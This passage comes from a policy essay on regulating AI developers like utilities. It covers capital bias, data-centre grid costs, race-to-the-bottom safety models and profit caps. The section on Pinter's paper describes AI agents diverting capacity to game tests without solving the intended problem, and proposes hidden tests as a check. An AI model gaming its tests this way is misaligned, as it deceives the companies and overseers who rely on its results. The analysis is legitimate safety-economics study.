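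*After the AI Crash* recommends a separation that would prevent this by barring companies that develop AI models from owning data centres. If the government then capped cloud companies' returns instead, the capital bias would move to them.

### Whether the conditions for overbuilding hold

The Averch–Johnson effect occurs only if the cap on returns binds, and a cap on a specialised AI developer might not. *After the AI Crash* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI expected negative cash flow until 2030 and that Anthropic expected a small profit no sooner than 2029. A 12% cap doesn't constrain a company that is losing money. It might bind later if the developer's models became very profitable.

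A cap on the rate of return of an entire profitable parent company, such as Alphabet, could limit its profits immediately. The company might then expand its AI business even at a loss, because the added compute would raise the profit it could earn from its other businesses under the cap, as Averch and Johnson predicted for firms that enter other markets.

The regulator would also find it hard to know whether there was a return gap. Under the capital asset pricing model, an error in the market risk premium matters more for a company with a high β, whose shares move strongly with the market. If experts disagree by one percentage point about the premium, they will disagree about the cost of equity by 0.75 points for a utility with a β of 0.75 and by two points for an AI developer with a β of 2. Two points is as large as the entire gap in the example. If the regulator underestimated the cost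 of equity, the developer would have a reason to build too little.

Even with a positive gap, the developer needs customers who can't leave if it is to profit from overbuilding. A utility that adds $1 billion to its rate base can usually raise its prices to pay for it. An AI developer that tried this might lose its customers to a rival with fewer idle chips. The regulator could protect it by capping every developer's return and setting a common price high enough to pay for all their chips, but then customers would lose the benefit of price competition. A developer with a real monopoly, perhaps because its model was far better than any other, wouldn't need this protection.

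The developer must also be able to use compute in place of people, which is easier to believe. Researchers can run more experiments instead of planning each one carefully, and they can train a larger model instead of looking for a more efficient method. Suppose engineers who cost $500 million a year could make training efficient enough to do without $5 billion of chips. Those chips would cost an average of $1.25 billion a year, so the engineers would save $750 million a year. If prices always followed costs, the developer would pass this saving on to customers and lose the $50 million a year of profit it would have made on the chips.

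Regulatory lag could reverse that choice. If prices already included the cost of the chips and stayed fixed for one year, the developer would keep that year's $750 million saving. It would take 15 years to lose as much from the smaller rate base.

Lag matters even more when the developer buys chips that prices don't yet include. Suppose the $50 billion of chips enters service just after a rate case, and the next case comes two years later. The developer forgoes about $30 billion of depreciation and return, roughly 12 times what it could gain from the gap. A utility that waits two years to charge for a power line loses only a small part of its cost, because the line will last for decades. A regulated developer would therefore have no reason to overbuild unless it had annual rate cases, prices based on forecasts, or a tracker for compute.

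Chips can also lose their value before they wear out. After two years, $30 billion of the original $50 billion is still in the rate base. Suppose new chips can do the same work for half the cost. To lower customers' bills, the regulator might let the developer charge for only $15 billion of the old chips and disallow the rest. The developer would then lose about $13 billion on the whole purchase, whereas it would gain $2.5 billion if nothing were disallowed. It breaks even on average if the chance of such a disallowance is about one in six.

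A regulator could reduce this risk by depreciating chips over three years instead of five. Customers would pay more at first, and the developer's total gain from the gap would fall from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion. The regulator could also promise never to disallow a chip that seemed sensible when the developer bought it. This promise would probably encourage overbuilding more than a slightly generous return would, because the developer would keep the gap while customers carried the risk.

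### What technology companies spend without a cap

Technology companies already spend heavily on compute without a regulated return. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

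The commitments extend well beyond this year. They total more than $3 trillion for these four companies and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. According to Mansabdar's *Making AI Equitable Requires Markets and Governments to Share the Gains*, companies first paid with cash from their older businesses, then borrowed heavily, and are now also raising money from shareholders.

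Some of the compute now being built may already be excessive. *After the AI Crash* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI companies will need $650 billion of annual revenue to justify $5 trillion of infrastructure over five years. OpenAI earned $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion, though both were growing quickly. *After the AI Crash* partly blames chip and cloud companies that invest in the developers who buy from them, because an independent supplier would have less reason to subsidise its customers. A capped return wouldn't remove the incentive to subsidise, but separating the suppliers from the developers might.

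An unregulated company takes these risks because it keeps the profit if they pay off. Suppose $50 billion of chips has a one-in-three chance of earning $120 billion, in present value after operating costs, and otherwise earns $20 billion. The average is about $53 billion, so the purchase is worthwhile. If a regulator caps the good outcome at $52.5 billion and doesn't change the bad one, the average falls to about $31 billion, and the company won't buy. If the regulator also makes customers cover the loss in the bad outcome, the purchase becomes safe and profitable.

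A cap on returns alone would probably reduce spending on risky projects, but a cap with guaranteed cost recovery could increase it. Who bears the loss if a project fails matters more here than the return gap.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that American utilities own 2–4% more capital for each extra point of return on equity. If the same relationship held for an AI developer, a two-point gap on equity would lead it to own 4–8% more compute. But they studied only companies that were already regulated, so their data can't show how a developer would respond when a government caps its return for the first time.

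The utilities also had captive customers, a duty to serve them and equipment that lasts for decades. The four companies plan to spend about 80% more in 2026 than they did in 2025, so a change of a few per cent would be almost impossible to detect.

### Electric utilities that build for data centres

Electric utilities already earn a regulated return on some of the infrastructure built for AI, because data centres need new power lines, substations and sometimes power plants. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* calls the utilities' incentive "spend more, make more". It reports that some large customers have offered to pay for their own grid equipment, or to build it and hand it over, and that many utilities have strongly opposed this. A capital bias would explain their opposition, since a utility earns no return on equipment a customer has paid for. Utilities may also have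 practical objections to connecting equipment somebody else built.

New demand can lower other customers' bills if it makes better use of the existing grid. The utility in the earlier example collects $1.7 billion for 17 billion kilowatt-hours, an average price of 10 cents. A group of data centres adds 3 billion kilowatt-hours, and everyone pays the same average price.

| What happens | Total cost per year | Average price |
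|---|---|---|
| No data centres | $1.7 billion | 10 cents |
| Data centres that cost $240 million a year to serve | $1.94 billion | 9.7 cents |
| Data centres that cost $420 million a year to serve | $2.12 billion | 10.6 cents |
| The same data centres close, but $300 million a year of grid costs remains | $2 billion | 11.8 cents |

American Affairs gives the example of North Dakota, which from 2019 to 2024 had the fastest growth in electricity demand and the steepest fall in retail prices, partly because earlier oil booms had left it with spare grid capacity. Most places now have little spare capacity at peak times, and new equipment has become expensive. Transformer prices have risen 89% since the start of 2019, compared with 29% for consumer prices in general. If data centres in these places pay only the average price, other customers pay part of the cost of serving them.

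Sharma Frank and Shah (2026), in *The Utility Math Monster Eating America's Cookies*, accept that large customers can lower bills but warn that the utility business model can prevent this. When new revenue would let a utility invest in more equipment without raising prices, it could do that instead of lowering bills.

The last row of the table shows the greater danger. A developer can build a data centre in about 18 months and may later move or close it, but customers pay for a power line over several decades. Nobody knows how much of the forecast demand will appear. Peak demand in Texas is a little under 90 gigawatts, but forecasts based partly on connection requests put it at 278 gigawatts by the end of the decade. American Affairs considers this impossible and notes that developers often file several requests to improve their chances of getting one connection.

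Ohio's largest dispute shows one way to shift the risk. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, stopped accepting new data-centre connections around Columbus in March 2023, when it faced requests for more than 30 gigawatts. In mid-2025 regulators approved a special tariff that requires a large data centre to sign a 12-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays for 85. It also owes a penalty if it leaves early.

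AEP Ohio has since cut its forecast from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Knowledge Problem reports criticism that the first forecast exaggerated demand and helped justify terms that have discouraged investment in data centres. But some developers may have withdrawn requests because they were never likely to build, in which case the tariff worked as intended. If the utility had built for 30 gigawatts and charged everyone the average price, its other customers would have paid for much of the unused equipment.

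Even this tariff leaves some risk with other customers. If the utility builds a power line for a data centre and depreciates it evenly over 40 years, 70% of the cost is still in the rate base when the 12-year contract ends. The remaining customers may have to pay for it unless the data centre stays, somebody else needs the line or the regulator disallows the cost.

In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for all the new grid equipment their data centres require and to build, bring or buy enough power to supply them. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *9 Policies for Addressing AI’s Energy Costs* describes a proposal to require by law that grid costs be allocated this way and to prevent utilities from overbuilding.

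Both approaches depend on tracing each cost to the customer who caused it. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that this is fairly easy for a local project but much harder for a regional upgrade, which may benefit customers in several jurisdictions. A utility can still earn its return on the upgrade while regulators argue over who should pay.

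## Whether a regulated return would slow a race between AI developers

A capped return would make winning a race between AI developers less profitable, so each would have less reason to skip testing to win. The cap would work best if it covered every serious rival and if developers mainly wanted to win for the money. Even then, developers might not use the extra time to make their models safer.

### A model of the race

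*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

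A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

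s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or mind losing more. They also take fewer when μ is low, because cutting corners then matters more than skill.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

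The table applies these formulas with μ set to 2.

| Enmity | Disaster risk, two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |

A capped return would lower e, but utility regulation would also affect the number of developers and how much they know about each other. A franchise would usually make the race safer if it left fewer developers in it. Rate cases that revealed each developer's spending and plans could make the race more dangerous.

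Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. They similarly conclude that when more firms share the same total resources, the firms spend more of them on speed.

### Narrowing the gap between winning and losing

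Suppose a month of extra testing would lower a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points. If winning is worth $100 billion in profit and losing is worth nothing, the month costs the developer $5 billion in expected profit. Suppose a regulator then caps the winner's return at two percentage points above its cost of capital. If the winner keeps $100 billion invested for ten years, winning is worth $20 billion, ignoring discounting, and the month of testing costs $1 billion.

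A regulator could also narrow the gap between winning and losing by letting the loser recover its costs. Suppose the loser would otherwise write off $40 billion of chips and data centres. The gap is then $140 billion, and the month costs $7 billion. The cap alone reduces that cost to $3 billion, and the cap with full cost recovery reduces it to $1 billion.

But somebody would have to pay that $40 billion, and a developer that has lost the race may have few customers to charge. Reimbursing losers could also attract more competitors. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) finds that when teams must pay for their own research and the winner takes everything, only the most competitive teams take part.

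*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) comes closest to modelling a profit cap. It adds a Windfall Clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Under the clause, developers commit to donating a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the paper's main example, which has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and known capabilities, the risk of disaster is 23% without the clause and zero if the firms agree to donate everything. Both firms do better on average with the clause as long as they consider the donation no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster.

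A smaller donation can be enough if the firms already know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and both firms value a donated dollar at 75 cents. Donating 57% of the windfall then makes full safety the leader's best choice.

These results depend on the firms valuing the donated money. If they consider it worthless, the clause has no effect on safety. An accident destroys the winner's prize, so a cap reduces the reward for winning and the potential loss from an accident by the same proportion.

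Suppose the month of testing lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 45% but raises the chance that its AI works from 80% to 85%. Its chance of winning with a working AI is then 40% without the test and 38.25% with it. A developer that cares only about the prize therefore skips the test, whether the prize is $100 billion or $20 billion.

A cap helps if the developer also has something to lose that the cap doesn't shrink. In the example, the test lowers the developer's chance of causing an accident from 10% to 6.75%. If the developer would have to pay $30 billion in damages for an accident, the test saves it about $1 billion on average. That is less than the $1.75 billion of expected profit it gives up by testing without a cap, but more than the $350 million it gives up with one. So a cap works better alongside liability for accidents. A regulator would undo this benefit if it let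 the developer pass the damages on to customers.

### Why developers might race anyway

Many of the rewards for winning, such as influence and national advantage, aren't profits. Suppose they are worth another $100 billion to the developer. The month of testing then costs $10 billion without the cap and $6 billion with it, so the cap removes 40% of the cost instead of 80%. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize, which is much easier to do with money than with influence.

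Governments may care even less about profit, and a cap on company returns would not reduce their fear of falling behind. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment even though both acknowledge that AGI could fail catastrophically.

The cap also has to apply to the developer in second place. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning implies that, when capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on how much the second team minds losing. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the second team's enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If a cap lowers that enmity to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. Capping only the leader would not change its safety level. An American cap might therefore slow a race between American developers, but it would do little to slow an American leader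 with an uncapped Chinese developer close behind.

Regulation could even make developers race harder, if they expected the government to give the winner an exclusive franchise like the one a utility usually has in its territory. A franchise that let the winner earn two percentage points above its cost of capital on $300 billion for 30 years would be worth $180 billion, undiscounted. A month of testing would then cost $9 billion, more than it would with no cap on returns.

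Even without a franchise, a developer with a capped return could increase its profit by putting more compute in its rate base, and it could use that compute to develop AI faster. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market, and the effect reverses at a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that regulating resources can improve welfare in some circumstances. A limit on compute would restrict resources more directly than a limit on returns.

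Staff might also leave for companies without a cap. An engineer who owns 0.01% of the winner would receive $10 million of a $100 billion profit, but only $2 million if the profit were capped at $20 billion. The developer could make up the difference in salary and charge customers for it, if the regulator considered the salary prudent. Most investors should be easier to keep, since the capped return would still exceed the cost of capital, but those who want a small chance of an enormous profit would probably go elsewhere.

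### Paying for safety work and for delay

Suppose the month of testing requires $50 million of staff time and computing. With a pass-through clause, customers would pay the $50 million, but even a capped developer would lose $1 billion from its lower chance of winning, so the clause would cover less than 5% of the total cost.

Pass-through also doesn't make a developer run the tests. A developer with fixed prices could skip them and keep the money, as PG&E did with its pipeline money. Pass-through removes that profit, but it doesn't reward the developer for running the tests, let alone for running them well. A developer could spend the whole $50 million on tests that its model was almost certain to pass, and the accounts would look the same as if it had searched hard for dangerous behaviour. Paying for good test results instead might encourage the kind of false reporting that Edison's bonuses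 did. A regulator would probably need its own inspectors to choose some of the tests and repeat others.

Delay is harder to pay for, because a lower chance of winning the race isn't an expense in the developer's accounts. A regulator wouldn't reimburse it under ordinary rules, but could write a rule that covered part of the cost of delay. If a developer has spent $12 billion training a model and its investors require 10% a year, waiting a month to release the model adds $100 million in financing costs, which the regulator could let the developer collect from customers later.

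Such a rule would need limits. If it paid the developer a 12% return while the model waited, the developer would collect $120 million for the month and gain $20 million from the delay, so it might prolong the testing unnecessarily. The payment also wouldn't restore the five percentage points of winning probability, which is by far the larger loss.

A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to test for the same month. No developer in its jurisdiction would then fall behind the others there by waiting, just as no reactor owner fell behind by obeying an order that applied to every plant. This doesn't require a capped return, but like the cap, it fails if a close rival is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Pooled research also avoids the disadvantage, because a developer can pay its share without delaying its own models.

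### Whether customers pay for safer models

Developers have some reason to invest in safety even without regulation, because customers may pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its AI as a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice, and the agencies pay for the consequences.

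The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. More training makes mistakes rarer, with diminishing returns. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The developer has no rivals, so this isn't a model of a race.

The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The developer may invest too little, because its training benefits every agency but it receives only part of the gain. Suppose training that costs $12 million would save ten agencies $2 million each. If the developer can collect only half of that $20 million through higher fees, it would lose $2 million, so it won't do the training.

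In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, as long as everyone stays in the market. A very strict standard might drive the developer out or persuade the agencies not to use AI. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes the different result partly to that model's simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

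Fines for accidents also increase safety investment but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, but someone has to fund them. Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of the cost of subsidizing the developer by taxing the companies that benefit, a tax similar to the surcharge that paid for gas research.

Tsoy doesn't study a capped return, but in Tsoy's model, a cap could remove the developer's incentive to invest in safety. The developer invests only because it can charge higher fees for a safer AI. If a regulator based those fees on the developer's costs, the developer could no longer charge more because its AI was safer. Customers would also cover the $12 million cost of the training, so the developer would have no financial reason to do it or to avoid it.

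### Whether markets restrain misaligned AI

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a November paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines companies that have already installed AI. In the paper, each company's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. The agent's objective includes the company's profit and the test score. As agents across the economy divert more capacity to the unauthorised task, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

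Market prices partly limit this diversion. When agents divert capacity, companies have less useful AI and need fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable. Because the agents' objective includes profit, they divert less than they would if wages stayed the same.

The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because it reduces expected profit but not the test score. The more agents expect others to divert, the less they gain from useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy could settle with about 3% or about 87% of its capacity diverted.

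Companies in the basic model install too much AI. Each ignores how its own capacity affects the common risk and wages. Wages rise when every company expands, and higher wages encourage diversion. In one example, companies install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. If the economy has two sectors, they can instead install too little. Expanding AI in one sector can make the other sector's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws that sector's agents back to useful work. A small expansion of one of the two sectors improved human welfare in 25 of the 27 variations Pinter tried.

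Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values to put into the one-sector version. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1–7% of capacity and that the annual chance of a common loss is 0.1–1.3%. These are guesses, and two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios imply annual chances of about 68% and 83%.

The most relevant result for rate-of-return regulation is that shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification, such as hidden tests that an agent can't easily game, improves welfare in the one-sector version of the model. Adding verification without cutting capacity may not improve welfare, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. A positive return gap would push a regulated company in the wrong direction, towards more chips instead of more staff to check what its AI is doing. Pinter studies a charge on AI capacity, which is nearly the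 opposite of a return gap. A small charge on both sectors improved welfare in all 27 variations.

### OpenAI's profit cap and shared ownership

When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, it voluntarily capped its first outside investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. To reach the cap in ten years, an investor would have had to earn more than 58% a year, while 12% a year would only triple the money in that time. The cap therefore resembled a Windfall Clause more than rate-of-return regulation, and it did not limit prices.

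OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which is a reason to doubt voluntary caps. The decision doesn't directly contradict Bova and colleagues' finding that firms would rarely want to leave a Windfall Clause, because their clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, whereas OpenAI's cap didn't bind its rivals. But even in their model, the leader would like to weaken the clause once it knows it is ahead.

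Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes sharing the winner's profits instead of capping them. People and governments around the world, including those of rival countries, could buy shares in the leading AI companies, perhaps with a limit, such as 20%, on any one country's stake. Bostrom, who also helped develop the original race model, hopes that rivals who own part of the winner will be less desperate to beat it.

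Suppose the owners of two developers each hold 20% of the other company. If winning is worth $100 billion, the winner's owners keep $80 billion and the loser's owners receive $20 billion. The difference between winning and losing falls from $100 billion to $60 billion, so a month of testing costs $3 billion instead of $5 billion. Total profit stays the same, so investors have less reason to leave than they would under a cap. But the managers who decide when to release a model may own shares only in their own company.

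Bostrom doesn't expect shares to end the race between countries. The leading company's government might restrict exports of the company's best AI, so a rival country could still want its own developer. Shareholding might make the rival's effort to build one smaller or less urgent. Bostrom also accepts that a company has little room to pause for safety work when others are close behind. A single leading company would have more room, especially if governments impeded its competitors or let it buy them, but Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

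This proposal conflicts with a strict cap on returns. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to nationalise AI companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them, because foreign investors need to trust that they will keep their share. A cap imposed after they invested would look like a broken promise. The government could announce the cap before they bought shares, but a 20% stake in the winner would then pay $4 billion instead of $20 billion, and a rival country would have less reason to rely on that stake.
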